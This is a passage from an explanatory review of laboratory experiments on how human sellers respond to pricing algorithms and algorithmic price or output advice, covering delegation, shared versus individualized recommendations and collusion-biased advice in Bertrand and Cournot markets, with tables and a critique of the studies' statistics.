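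When sellers could delegate to the algorithm, prices were low by the last supergame mostly because of markets where both sellers had chosen not to. Both sellers delegated in only about a quarter of the markets, and markets where only one did averaged 2.89. In more than a quarter of the markets, neither seller delegated, and the average price was only 1.42. Without those markets, the overall average would have been between 3.2 and 3.3, slightly above the price in the version with no software.

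### Why adopting was still the better choice on average

Normann and colleagues calculated what sellers earned per round, averaged over the five supergames, according to whether they and their rivals used the algorithm.

| Seller's own profit per round | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegation:** seller uses it | 120.00 | 57.46 |
| **Delegation:** seller does not | 95.22 | 50.34 |
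| **Advice:** seller uses it | 68.66 | 60.77 |
| **Advice:** seller does not | 61.49 | 70.00 |

A seller who could delegate to the software earned more by doing so, whether or not her rival also delegated. The gain was about 25 per round if the rival delegated and about 7 if not.

With advice, signing up was better against a rival who had also signed up and worse against one who hadn't, though the figure of 70.00 comes from very few markets. If the four numbers are accurate, signing up was worthwhile when the chance of meeting another user was above 56%. About 83% of participants signed up, so it was the better choice, but only by around 4 per round.

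Delegating paid better, but fewer people did it over time because participants saw only their own results, which were often discouraging. When a seller delegated and her rival did not, she earned 57 on average and the rival earned 95. In the first supergame, 59% of the delegators in these mixed markets earned less than the average seller in markets where nobody delegated. In later supergames, the share ranged from 44% to 76%. The average for delegators was higher because some of them met rivals who left the price at 4.

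The table also compares different people, and sellers who refuse to delegate may be more competitive than those who accept. If so, a cooperative seller who refused might have earned more than 50 against another refuser. The 120 doesn't have this problem, since two copies of the algorithm always produce it.

### Undercutting, then resetting the algorithm

A person who faces the algorithm can earn 120 in every round by charging 4. In the mixed markets under delegation, 26.6% of the sellers who set their own prices consistently charged 4. In 44 of the 127 mixed markets (34.6%), the seller undercut the algorithm by charging 3, charged 1 in the next round so that the algorithm would return to 4, and then undercut it again.

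This cycle earns her 180 in the first round, when she serves all 60 buyers at a price of 3. In the second, both sellers charge 1 and she earns 30. Since there is a 95% chance that the second round takes place, she can expect

180 + 0.95 × 30 = 208.5.

If she charges 4 in both rounds, she can expect

120 + 0.95 × 120 = 234.

The cycle therefore loses her money, however often she repeats it. Over two full rounds she averages 105 per round instead of 120, a loss of 15. Her rival, who delegated, earns nothing in one round and 30 in the next, for an average of 15 and a loss of 105 per round. In the experiment, delegators who faced these cycles earned 21.1 per round, compared with 90.4 for delegators in the other mixed markets.

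A seller who had just earned 21 per round had an obvious reason to set her own prices next time. The cycles may therefore explain some of the low prices in markets where nobody delegated, even though prices in the mixed markets were not especially low. Some sellers also began a supergame by undercutting to find out whether their rival had delegated. Normann and colleagues suggest that when the rival was a person, this spoiled the chance of cooperation.

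### Overriding the advice to punish

Sellers followed only some of the advice and got worse results than if they had ignored it all or followed it all. Prices should have matched those in markets without software if sellers had ignored the advice, while following it would have let them share the market at a price of 4.

When the algorithm recommended 4, sellers charged 4 in 50% to 79% of cases, depending on the supergame. Those who deviated charged about 1.8 on average, 2.21 below the recommendation. That is a much bigger cut than a seller needs against a rival who charges 4, since a price of 3 already wins every buyer. Sellers who cut this far probably expected their rivals to ignore the recommendation too.

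After any mismatch, the algorithm recommended 1. Sellers then charged more than 1 in between 32% and 43% of cases, by 1.66 on average. Charging more than the recommendation can lower prices by delaying the return to a recommendation of 4, which happens only after both sellers have charged the same price, either 1 or 4, in the same round. If each seller independently overrides a recommendation of 1 a third of the time, both will charge 1 in only 4/9 of rounds. The algorithm will then recommend 1 for an average of 2.25 rounds instead of one, longer than the 1.91 rounds that Normann and colleagues observed.

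The punishment phases lasted 1.68 rounds on average when both sellers had signed up for advice, and 3.06 when only one had. They lasted 1.25 rounds in mixed markets under delegation, where the algorithm charged 1 without fail and only one person had to match it.

After a punishment phase, sellers rejected the first recommendation of 4 in 63% of cases, which often led straight to another punishment phase. The two low-priced rounds would have done little harm if the price had then stayed at 4 for the rest of the supergame. Pairs without software gradually worked up to a common price, and Normann and colleagues conclude that the recommendations interfered with this learning. The rule probably contributed by punishing partial collusion, since a pair that had settled on 3 would see a recommendation of 1 in the next round.

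### Spite, distrust, confusion or selection?

Normann and colleagues argue that the sellers who undercut and reset the algorithm were willing to lose money to finish ahead of their rivals. These sellers had practised against the algorithm and read that it could not be exploited. Their behaviour also suggests that they understood it well, because they charged exactly 1 to bring it back to 4.

But a seller can learn how to reset the algorithm without realizing that doing so is unprofitable. The 180 she earns in one round is easy to notice, and even with the lower profit in the next round, her average of 105 is only an eighth below what she would earn by cooperating. If she compares that average with her rival's 15, or with her profits in earlier supergames against people, she will probably think the cycle is working.

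A 2023 experiment by Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, which Normann and colleagues cite, also suggests that people undercut too often when they have nobody to spite. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a robot. In each round of this game, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The robot cooperated until the person defected and then defected for good, a strategy called a grim trigger. Participants knew this, and no other person's earnings were at stake, but most still defected too often. Normann and colleagues mention the study because the behaviour resembles what they saw, but it weakens the case for spite because it shows that people make this kind of mistake without any.

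Werner's own experiment gives similar evidence. He had people play against the learned rule in markets with one or two algorithms. With three sellers, undercutting and resetting is actually profitable. Charging 4 earns the person 80 per round, so two rounds are worth 156. Charging 3 and then 1 is worth 180 + 0.95 × 20 = 199. If people were choosing the cycle for profit, many more should have used it in the larger market. Werner estimates that 29% used it in each market, with standard errors of 8 and 10 percentage points. A spiteful person might use the cycle in either market, and so might someone who never calculates the profit. An experimenter could separate these two explanations by comparing what people do when the algorithm's profit goes to another participant with what they do when it goes to nobody.

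Selection matters too, because the people who undercut delegators had already declined to delegate. Werner randomly assigned people to face the algorithm, and he estimates that 61% of those in the two-seller market always cooperated with it in the last supergame. Among Normann and colleagues' refusers, only 26.6% cooperated consistently. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Werner's method allows for occasional mistakes, but the gap is what we would expect if refusers were unusually competitive. Normann and colleagues also point out that when both sellers had refused, prices in the first supergame were already 0.88 below those in markets without software. This is weak evidence on its own, because both sellers refused in only four markets.

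Normann and colleagues suggest that sellers with advice showed a narrower form of algorithm aversion, in which they accepted the software in general but lost trust in particular recommendations that looked costly to follow. They draw on earlier forecasting research in which people lost more trust in an algorithm after seeing it make one mistake than they did in a human who made a similar mistake.

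This could be right, but a seller may have good reasons to override a recommendation of 1 that have nothing to do with software. If she expects her rival to ignore the advice and charge 3, she earns 60 by charging 1 and 120 by charging 2. She may also hope that her rival will join her at 4 immediately, which would end the punishment phase too. And nobody had told her the rule, so she may not have realized that both sellers had to charge 1. Normann and colleagues didn't test the same recommendations from a human adviser, so their results can't show that people overrode them because they came from an algorithm.

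### When nobody can refuse the algorithm

In other experiments, the researchers decide which sellers use an algorithm, and the algorithm sets those sellers' prices. Because sellers can neither choose whether to use the algorithm nor override its prices, these experiments isolate how people respond to a rival whose behaviour is fixed.

Werner ran his experiment online in 2021 with 313 participants. The buyers, possible prices and chance of another round were the same as in the later study by Normann and colleagues, but he used markets of two and three sellers and only three supergames. Participants knew which rivals were algorithms, but not what rule the algorithms followed. People might treat an algorithm differently if nobody received its profits, so Werner paid them to a participant who made no decisions. The prices for all-algorithm markets come from his simulations.

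| Sellers in the market | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm made no detectable difference to the average price (p = 0.84), but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. Markets with one person and one algorithm varied widely. Some people charged 4 throughout, while others undercut and reset the algorithm every other round, so the price swung between 3 and 1.

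With three sellers, a single algorithm seems to have lowered prices, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). This is probably for the same reason that advice failed for Normann and colleagues' sellers. After a deviation, the algorithm returns to a price of 4 only if all three sellers charge 1, or all three charge 4, in the same round. One person facing two algorithms can arrange that alone, but two people have to coordinate without talking. Werner found that most pairs failed and ended up charging 1 all the time. Even three algorithms had no lasting advantage over people. By the third supergame, prices in markets of three people averaged 2.40, which was not significantly different from prices in markets of three algorithms (p = 0.98).

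Werner also tested people against pairs of algorithms that used longer and more complicated punishments and that nobody could profitably exploit. In every supergame, market prices were lower than with the simple rule. He suggests that people find it hard to cooperate with a strategy they can't work out.

Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found that one algorithm among three sellers can raise prices. Their 309 participants chose between a high price of 100 and a low price of 60. A seller earned 800 if all three chose the high price, 1,440 if she alone chose the low one, and 480 if everyone chose the low one. The experiment had three supergames of at least 20 rounds each. In some markets, an algorithm set the price for one of the three participants, who collected the profit.

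The algorithm started with the high price. After that, it chose the high price every time if both rivals had just done so, half the time if one had, and never if neither had. This is a three-player version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move.

Half the participants knew whether their market included an algorithm, while the other half knew only that there was a 50% chance it did. The table shows how often sellers, including the algorithm, chose the high price in rounds 6 to 19, which leaves out the unsettled start and end of each supergame.

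| Share of high prices | First supergame | Last supergame | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, not told | 12.3% | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| Two people and an algorithm, not told | 11.1% | 50.6% | 33.7% |
| Three people, told | 23.3% | 27.7% | 26.2% |
| Two people and an algorithm, told | 16.2% | 38.1% | 28.2% |

When participants didn't know whether they faced an algorithm, its presence significantly increased the share of high prices. When they did know, the increase was small and not significant. The effect of knowing was not significant either, so these results don't establish that people cooperate less with a rival they know to be software. Participants who hadn't been told apparently took failed cooperation as a sign of software. On average, those in markets without an algorithm put the chance that one was present at 58%, while those in markets with one put it at 46%.

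The algorithm removes some of the doubt about what rivals will do. Suppose a seller thinks each human rival has an even chance of starting with the high price. With two human rivals, the chance that both do is 1/4. With one human and the algorithm, which starts with the high price, it is 1/2. If anything, the algorithm made undercutting more profitable, so a lower payoff from undercutting does not explain the higher prices. Normann and Sternberg calculate that when the other sellers all use a grim trigger, sellers can sustain the high price if the chance of another round is at least 0.67. Replacing one of those sellers with this more forgiving algorithm raises the threshold to about 0.69.

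Normann and Sternberg's algorithm also gave people a gentler way back to high prices than Werner's rule, which requires everyone to charge 1 first. When one of its two rivals had just chosen the high price and the other the low one, the algorithm chose the high price half the time, while people in the same position did so 26% of the time. A seller who wanted to restore cooperation could therefore choose the high price alone and have an even chance that the algorithm would do the same in the next round. The algorithm never chooses the high price right after both rivals have chosen the low one. Werner's rule goes back to 4 once everyone has charged 1, even if the same people have undercut it many times before, which keeps rewarding them for undercutting.

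These differences could explain why one algorithm raised prices among three sellers in one experiment and seems to have lowered them in the other. But Normann and Sternberg's participants also had only two prices to choose from, which makes it easier to agree on one. Nobody has tested the two algorithms in the same market.

Schauer and Schnurr (2022), in *Competition Between Human and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Markets*, ran a laboratory market in near real time. In their preliminary findings, people and self-learning algorithms colluded with each other, but less than people did with people or algorithms did with algorithms. This agrees with Werner's result that algorithms collude best with other algorithms, but not with his finding that a mixed pair colludes about as well as two people.

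Sellers in these experiments don't choose whether to adopt the algorithm, but the results suggest that they would often prefer not to adopt it first. In Normann and Sternberg's markets, the algorithm increased profits overall, but the participants it decided for earned significantly less than their rivals, because it sometimes kept the high price while a rival undercut it. In Werner's two-seller markets, a participant with the algorithm earned about 67 per round against a person, less than the 74 that two people earned against each other. If both had used the algorithm, each would have earned about 120. Werner cites a similar finding from real markets by Assad, Clark and colleagues. Where two German petrol stations competed, margins rose only after both had adopted pricing algorithms.

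## Does it matter whether rivals see the same price advice?

In the experiments by Hunold and Werner and by Normann and colleagues, rivals who received advice in the same round always saw the same recommended price. A seller who receives shared advice also learns what her rivals have been told to charge. Rebholz and colleagues tried to separate the effect of this information from the effect of the recommendation itself by giving some sellers a recommendation that nobody else could see. If anything, shared advice influenced prices less than private advice, contrary to what they expected. Sellers with either kind of advice charged less on average than sellers with none.

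This experiment was smaller than the one on quantity competition, which takes up most of their paper. It appears as Experiment 1 in the first version, from November 2025, and as a pilot in the current version.

### Advice with no threat behind it

In the experiment, 107 participants played ten periods in markets of three sellers. Each seller chose a price from 10 to 100, and the lowest price won, so the equilibrium price was 10. Some participants received individualized advice, some shared advice, and the rest none. The instructions disclosed whether advice was shared and compared the adviser to generative AI, whose answers vary from one request to the next. The recommended prices varied around an average of 55.

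In the repeated markets described earlier, fear of a punishment phase could stop a seller from undercutting. In this experiment, the researchers reshuffled the sellers after every period, so a seller who undercut her rivals would probably face different ones next time, and those she had undercut had no good way to retaliate. Unlike the advice from Hunold and Werner's RecTheory, a shared recommendation of 55 in this market is never worth following if everyone else follows it, because charging 54 takes the whole market. Any effect on prices therefore had to come from how the recommendation changed sellers' thinking.

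### Counting down from 55

Rebholz and colleagues based their prediction on how many steps ahead people reason. Suppose all three sellers see a recommendation of 55. A seller who doesn't think about her rivals charges 55. One who expects her rivals to do that charges 54, and one who expects them to charge 54 charges 53. Economists call these sellers level 0, level 1 and level 2, so a level-k seller charges 55 − k. A seller would have to be at level 45 to reach the equilibrium.

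People rarely reason more than a few steps about what their rivals will do. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a game by Arad and Rubinstein in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels, and a player earns a bonus by asking for exactly one less than the other. A mixture of level-0 to level-3 reasoning and some random choices best explained what people did. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026), which classifies players by the reasons they give, describes a level-1 player as someone who undercuts the others without realizing that they will be strategic too. Repetition does not seem to change this much. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) asked participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma for their strategies and their beliefs about other people's strategies. They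 classified a substantial share as level 1 or level 2, though more experienced participants tended to reason at higher levels.

If sellers in the price experiment had stopped after at most three steps, shared advice of 55 would have kept their prices between 52 and 55.

Individualized advice leaves a seller much less certain what her rivals will charge, because she doesn't know what they were advised. Suppose the seller with the lowest price wins and earns a profit equal to that price. She has two rivals, each equally likely to be advised to charge 45, 55 or 65, and she expects both to follow their advice. If she charges 54, she wins only when neither rival was advised to charge 45. The probability of that is 4/9, so her expected profit is 24. If she charges 44, she is certain to win and earns 44. She therefore undercuts to 44 after one step of reasoning, whereas if all the sellers had seen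 the same recommendation of 55, she would have gone down only to 54.

So there was good reason to expect shared advice to keep more of its influence, because it shows each seller the number her rivals are reasoning from. Earlier evidence also supported this expectation. In *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games*, Cornand and Heinemann studied a game in which a player's best action was a weighted average of an unknown quantity and what she expected the others to do. Participants received one signal that everyone could see and one private signal, and on average they gave the public signal more weight.

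*Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* reports a similar advantage for advice passed from one group of participants to the next. They played a minimum-effort game, in which the lowest effort anyone makes limits what the group can achieve. Participants were most likely to coordinate well when the advice was public and everyone knew that everyone had received it. But that game rewards players for matching each other, whereas a seller in a price war can use her rivals' price advice to undercut them.

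### Higher prices at first, lower ones later

Rebholz and colleagues fitted a straight line to the prices in each group. Sellers without advice started at 30.59. Sellers with individualized advice started 6.76 higher, while sellers with shared advice started no higher than those without advice. Prices then fell steeply in both advised groups but hardly changed among sellers without advice.

The evidence for the higher start is weak. The p-value is .096 on the usual two-sided test, which checks for a price change in either direction. Rebholz and colleagues had predicted a rise, so they used a one-sided test, which halves the p-value to .048, and counted the result as support. That is legitimate if they made the prediction before seeing the data, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise. A p-value of .096 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 15, so the true effect could be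 anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate. The reshuffling adds to the uncertainty because each seller could influence many others over the ten periods.

To calculate the final prices, we need to know whether Rebholz and colleagues numbered the periods from 0 or 1. If they started at 0, the last period is 9, and the final price is the starting price plus nine times the change per period. If they started at 1, the reported "starting price" belongs to a period that nobody played. They don't state which numbering they used for this experiment, but the lines and curves they fitted to the same prices agree only if the numbering starts at 0.

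On that basis, the lines give an average last-period price of 32.7 without advice, 16.4 with individualized advice and 13.2 with shared advice. The software was still recommending prices of around 55.

The curves fit the data better than the straight lines. With individualized advice, the curve falls from 44.0 to 20.4, and with shared advice it falls from 38.9 to 16.9. Shared advice therefore probably raised prices at the beginning, by about 8 units, which the straight line did not show because it could not bend. The order of the two groups is still the reverse of the prediction, but I would not put much weight on a gap of 5 units when the estimates are this imprecise.

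Counting down from the recommended price of 55 can't by itself explain an average price of 38.9, which is 16 steps lower. But it might explain what some sellers did. If 35% of them charged 54 and the rest charged what sellers without advice charged, the average would be about 39.

Prices fell by about 2.5 per period on average in both advised groups, rather than one unit at a time. This is not very surprising, because sellers compete against the lowest price in their market, not the average. A seller who charges 54 and meets a rival charging 25 would have had to cut her price by 30 to win.

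The first few periods resemble the jump and collapse that Hunold and Werner found. Rebholz and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that shared advice can make price collusion easier, but shared advice did not reliably keep prices up in either experiment.

### Did advice make the market more competitive?

In the last period, sellers advised to charge 55 charged about half as much on average as sellers without advice. But a few very high prices held up the average of 32.7 among sellers without advice, so it is a poor guide to what a typical seller charged and a worse one to what buyers paid.

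Suppose three sellers charge 11, 12 and 75. Their average price is 32.7, but buyers pay 11. If the third seller drops to 50, the average falls to 24.3 and buyers still pay 11. Advice could therefore lower the average substantially just by discouraging prices that had no chance of winning. Finding out whether buyers gained would require comparing the winning prices.

A seller who charges 75 in such a market may understand what she is doing. When the going price is close to 10, even the winning seller earns little, so she gives up little by charging more. She may be bored, or she may hope that others will see her price and raise theirs, though the reshuffling makes that unlikely.

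### Recommendations as a ceiling

There is some direct evidence that advice discouraged high prices. Sellers rarely charged more than their recommendation. They did so for 13 of 360 prices (3.61%) with individualized advice and 9 of 350 (2.57%) with shared advice. Rebholz and colleagues describe the recommendation as a soft upper bound, a limit that sellers could exceed but seldom did.

These percentages are weak evidence by themselves. Competition pushes prices towards 10, so most prices would be below a recommendation near 55 even if every seller ignored the advice. Rebholz and colleagues needed to know how often prices would exceed the recommendations by chance.

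They used a permutation test, which keeps all the prices and recommendations but shuffles which recommendation goes with which price. Suppose one seller charged 48 after seeing 52, and another charged 38 after seeing 40. Neither went above her advice. If we swap the two recommendations, the price of 48 is paired with 40 and exceeds it. Shuffling many times shows how often prices would exceed the advice if sellers had ignored the particular number they saw.

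| | Individualized advice | Shared advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prices above the seller's own recommendation | 3.61% | 2.57% |
| Prices above a reshuffled recommendation | 10.76% | 6.05% |

Only 13 prices were above the recommendation with individualized advice and only 9 with shared advice, compared with about 39 and 21 expected by chance. So sellers were responding to the specific number they saw, not just to the presence of an adviser or a general impression that prices in the 50s were normal.

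I find this more informative than the regression because it compares each price with the advice the same seller had just received. It still rests on 22 prices in total. The shuffling also treats every price as independent evidence, although each participant supplied ten. When advice was shared, three sellers at a time also responded to the same number.

The advice was supposed to pull prices up, so it is strange that sellers treated it as a ceiling. A seller who had planned to charge 20 can treat 55 as an upper limit without changing her price. The limit affects only sellers who would have charged more, and it lowers their prices, contrary to the advice's purpose. This could reconcile the two halves of the result. Early on, the recommendation may have pulled low prices up. Later, when most sellers had learned to ignore it as a target, it may still have kept the occasional seller from charging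 75 or 100.

### Anchoring, beliefs about rivals, or ownership?

The simplest explanation for the ceiling is anchoring, people's tendency to give answers close to a number they have seen, even when it isn't useful. A seller who starts from 55 knows she has to undercut her rivals, so she adjusts downwards and never considers higher prices. Anchoring doesn't require her to trust the software or think about what her rivals have seen. It would also raise early prices, but this effect would fade as sellers learn from their results.

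Sellers may instead have used the recommendation to predict their rivals' prices. If everyone has seen 55 and nobody is likely to go higher, a price of 60 is almost sure to lose. This reasoning is much stronger with shared advice, because a seller with individualized advice of 55 has to allow for rivals who have seen 65. If sellers reasoned this way, they should have treated the recommendation as a firmer ceiling when advice was shared. They don't appear to have done so, though there are few cases to judge from. With individualized advice, prices broke the ceiling about a third as often as expected by chance, and with shared advice about two-fifths as often.

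Neither explanation accounts for the higher early prices with individualized advice, if that difference is real. Anchoring should have the same effect whether or not rivals see the number, and beliefs about rivals should make shared advice more effective. Rebholz and colleagues suggest that people may value individualized advice more because it feels like their own, just as they tend to value things more when they own them, or, more simply, because the word "individualized" sounds like a mark of quality. Since the instructions drew attention to the difference, some participants may also have responded to the label because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

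Rebholz and colleagues did not test any of these mechanisms directly. In their later quantity experiment, they asked participants how well the algorithm had responded to their individual behaviour, and the ratings did not differ significantly between individualized and shared advice. This counts somewhat against the ownership explanation, which assumes that people feel individualized advice is more their own.

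## Can biased advice hold down output in a quantity market?

In the price experiment by Rebholz and colleagues, advice raised prices for a few periods at most. In their second experiment, participants chose how much to produce, and the effect of advice lasted longer. Firms that received recommendations biased towards low output ended up producing less than firms with unbiased recommendations, and much less than firms with none. The evidence that the biased advice raised profits is weaker, and participants did not follow it very closely.

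In February 2025, 129 people from the UK played the game online in 43 groups of three, which stayed together for all 25 periods. Some groups had no advice. In others, the software gave each firm individualized equilibrium advice, meant to guide the market to the Nash equilibrium, or gave all three firms the same equilibrium advice. In the fourth condition, each firm received individualized advice with a collusive bias. That makes about 11 groups per condition. (A technical fault displayed the wrong advice to one further group, which the researchers excluded.)

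Participants knew whether their advice was individualized or shared, but not whether it was biased. They read in the instructions that the recommendations drew on earlier behaviour in the market. After each period, they saw what all three firms had produced, the price and their own profit. They received £2 for taking part, and their profits earned them tickets in a raffle for four prizes of £15. The raffle was worth less than 50p per person on average, so little money depended on any single decision.

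### Solving the game

Each firm could produce between 0 and 100 units, at a cost of 1 per unit. The price was 100 minus the total output of the three firms, or 0 if they produced more than 100. As long as the price is above 0, a firm that produces q in a market with total output Q earns

(99 − Q) × q.

If its two rivals together produce R, this is (99 − R − q) × q. The two factors always add up to 99 − R, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The firm's best response is therefore

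q = (99 − R)/2,

or 0 if the rivals produce more than 99. A firm that misses its best response by x units earns x² less than it could have. Small mistakes are thus very cheap: being 2 units off costs 4, in a game where firms typically earn several hundred per period.

When all three firms produce the same quantity, R equals 2q, and q = (99 − 2q)/2 has a single solution, 24.75. At this Nash equilibrium, the price is 25.75 and each firm earns about 613. Total profit is highest when the firms produce 49.5 units between them, or 16.5 each. At this monopoly level, the price is 50.50 and each firm earns about 817, a third more than in equilibrium.

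A firm can gain by abandoning that arrangement. If its rivals produce 16.5 each, its best response is to produce 33, which earns it 1,089. But the rivals still earn about 545 each, so restraint is much less risky than in the price games.

In a quantity market, restraint by one firm does not encourage restraint by the others. When a rival cuts its output by one unit, the price rises and a firm's best response is to produce half a unit more. In a price market, a rival's higher price makes it safer to charge more. Rebholz and colleagues note that earlier experiments have generally found less collusion in quantity markets than in price markets. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) reviewed earlier quantity experiments and ran new ones. They found some collusion in markets with two firms, while markets with three tended to produce at the Nash level. The biased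 advice therefore had to reduce output in a market where firms do not usually collude on their own.

### How the software calculated its advice

In the first period, the software drew its recommendations at random from values around 55 in all three advice conditions. This was bad advice, because three firms that each produced 55 units would drive the price to 0 and lose 55 apiece. Rebholz and colleagues chose a high starting point so that the market would approach the equilibrium slowly enough to observe.

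From the second period on, the software calculated each firm's best response to what its two rivals had just produced and added random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Firms with individualized equilibrium advice saw their own best response, while firms with shared advice all saw the average of the three. In the collusive condition, the software subtracted 8.25 from each firm's best response, because that is the difference between the equilibrium quantity and a firm's share of the monopoly quantity.

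Here is what the software would recommend, before the noise, to three firms that had just produced 20, 25 and 30 units.

| Firm's last output | Individualized equilibrium advice | Shared equilibrium advice | Individualized collusive advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 24.5 | 13.75 |
| 25 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 16.25 |
| 30 | 27 | 24.5 | 18.75 |

The collusive advice would have told firms to raise output again if they reached the monopoly level. If all three firms were producing 16.5, each firm's best response would be 33. The software would subtract 8.25 and recommend 24.75, the ordinary equilibrium quantity. Rebholz and colleagues knew that the algorithm would recommend breaking away whenever output was low, and describe this as imitating the instability of collusion.

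### What would happen if everyone obeyed

The advice formulas, without the noise, show where perfect obedience would lead. This is arithmetic, not a result of the experiment.

Three firms that start with equal outputs and always follow equilibrium advice reach the equilibrium only if they start there. If each has just produced q, each firm's rivals produced 2q in total, and the software recommends 49.5 − q. If all three follow that advice, the next recommendation is 49.5 − (49.5 − q), which is q again. Firms that start at 30 units therefore alternate between 30 and 19.5 for the rest of the game.

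Starting at 55 is worse. The formula gives a negative number, so the firms would produce nothing in the second period. In the third, each firm's best response to rivals who produce nothing is 49.5, and if all three produce that much, the price falls to 0. In the fourth period they would produce nothing again. Firms that always followed the advice would alternate between earning nothing and losing 49.5 each.

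Theocharis showed in 1960 that when three firms keep playing best responses to each other's last output, their outputs oscillate around the equilibrium, and that with four or more firms the swings grow. In *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to any number of firms with different costs, where output cannot fall below zero. They proved that such a market either converges to an equilibrium or ends up in a two-period cycle.

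With collusive advice, three firms that each produce q move to 41.25 − q. Their output also alternates, but around 20.6 units instead of 24.75. This resting point is only half as far below the equilibrium as 16.5 is, because the software subtracts 8.25 from a best response that rises when rivals produce less. The software would have had to subtract 16.5 to make 16.5 the resting point.

The advice works much better if people follow it only part of the way. If three firms have each produced 30 units, the equilibrium advice is to produce 19.5. When they all move halfway there, they produce 24.75 each, which is the equilibrium. The collusive advice is to produce 11.25, and moving halfway takes them to 20.6, the output at which the market settles under that advice. If they consistently move some other part of the distance, they reach the same output more slowly. Output swings up and down indefinitely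 only if they always follow the advice fully.

There is good evidence that people adjust partially in this kind of market. In *Stability of the Cournot Process*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002) used the same demand and costs with four firms. Such a market should fluctuate wildly if everyone plays best responses. They gave 48 students at Humboldt University in Berlin a calculator with a button that showed the most profitable output for any quantity the rivals might produce. The students used the calculator in two out of three periods on average.

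But when participants could freely change their output, they moved exactly to the best response to their rivals' last output only about 5% of the time. In another 21.5% of cases they moved away from it, and in most of the rest they fell short of it. Total output averaged about 83 units, near the equilibrium of 79.2, and fluctuated less in the second half of the game than in the first. In a second version, participants were randomly prevented from changing their output a third of the time. In theory this should have calmed the market, but it made no noticeable difference because output did not swing explosively even without the restriction.

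Huck and colleagues found that a mixture of best responses and copying the rivals' average output described these choices fairly well. Unlike the later software, their calculator required participants to ask for the answer and supply their own guess about rivals. Participants could still have moved straight to the best response at any time with a few clicks, but they rarely did.

### Biased advice lowered output

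Rebholz and colleagues fitted straight lines to output and profits in each condition. The table shows the final values of these lines, in period 25, and the price that each level of output implies.

| | Output per firm | Implied price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualized collusive advice | 21.5 | 35.6 | 701 |
| Individualized equilibrium advice | 24.9 | 25.4 | 591 |
| Shared equilibrium advice | 27.4 | 17.8 | 448 |
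| No advice | 27.6 | 17.2 | 435 |
| *Nash equilibrium* | *24.75* | *25.75* | *613* |
| *Monopoly level* | *16.5* | *50.5* | *817* |

The output of firms with collusive advice ended about 40% of the way from the equilibrium level to the monopoly level. These firms produced significantly less than firms with shared advice or no advice (p < .001 for both), and less than firms with individualized equilibrium advice (p = .045).

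The last of these comparisons matters most for the question of bias. Individualized equilibrium advice and individualized collusive advice came with the same description and the same random noise, and differed only in the 8.25 units that the software subtracted. Final output differed by 3.4 units. If firms had partially followed the advice, as in the example above, the gap would have been 4.1 units, so the estimate is about what one would expect. But it is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 6.7 units, so the effect could be almost zero or larger than the advice formula would predict.

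The profit comparison between the two kinds of individualized advice is inconclusive. Firms with collusive advice earned about 109 more per period by the end, but the difference is not significant on the usual two-sided test (p = .091). Rebholz and colleagues count it as significant on a one-sided test. Firms with collusive advice also earned 252 more than firms with shared advice and 265 more than firms with no advice, and both differences are clearly significant.

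If output fell by 3.4 units per firm, profit should have risen, because the rules of the game tie profit to output. Three firms producing 21.5 units each earn about 742 apiece, compared with about 610 when each produces 24.9. The result for profit may be weaker because profits vary more from group to group. For a given average output, firms also earn less if total output swings from one period to the next. But if the true effect on output is near the bottom of its confidence interval, the gain in profit would be small.

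The straight lines may also exaggerate how low output fell with advice. The first recommendation of around 55 pushed output up at the start, and a straight line tilts downwards to fit those early periods. For example, if firms produced 20 extra units in the first of 25 periods and then held output constant, the line would end about 1.4 units below their actual output. Rebholz and colleagues tried to fit curves instead, but the models did not converge. The problem largely cancels out when comparing the two kinds of individualized advice, which started with the same high recommendations, but not when comparing firms that had advice with firms that had none.

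### The firms without advice overproduced

We should also be careful with that comparison because the firms without advice behaved unexpectedly. They started almost exactly at the equilibrium, then drifted towards the point where the price only covers the cost of production, which with three firms is 33 units each. By the last period, they were producing 12% more than the equilibrium quantity.

The feedback may have caused the drift. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997), in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, found that some people copy successful rivals if they have enough information, and that markets become more competitive when they do. In this experiment, participants could see every firm's output and work out its profit. With outputs of 20, 25 and 30, the firms earn 480, 600 and 720, so the firm that produces the most looks the most successful. If the other two copy it, all three earn 270.

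Advice may have protected firms against this mistake by giving them something other than a rival to copy. This effect would not be collusive. If so, an estimated 2.7 units of the 6.1-unit gap between collusive advice and no advice come from helping firms avoid overproduction, and the other 3.4 come from the bias, though neither estimate is precise.

The size of the gap may also depend on when the game stops. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) ran a much longer quantity game in which participants did not know how their choices determined profits, but could see every rival's output and earnings. Their markets became highly competitive within 50 periods. After about 100 periods, behaviour changed, and output eventually fell far below the equilibrium, even though participants received no advice. Participants in the advice experiment knew the rules for profits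 and might have learned faster, but their game lasted only 25 periods. It could easily have ended while output among firms without advice was still rising and would later have fallen.

### Did participants follow the advice?

Rebholz and colleagues interpret the low output as people aligning their behaviour with a biased recommendation. The researchers assigned the advice, so the differences in output are evidence that it affected how much participants produced, but they don't show that participants followed it.

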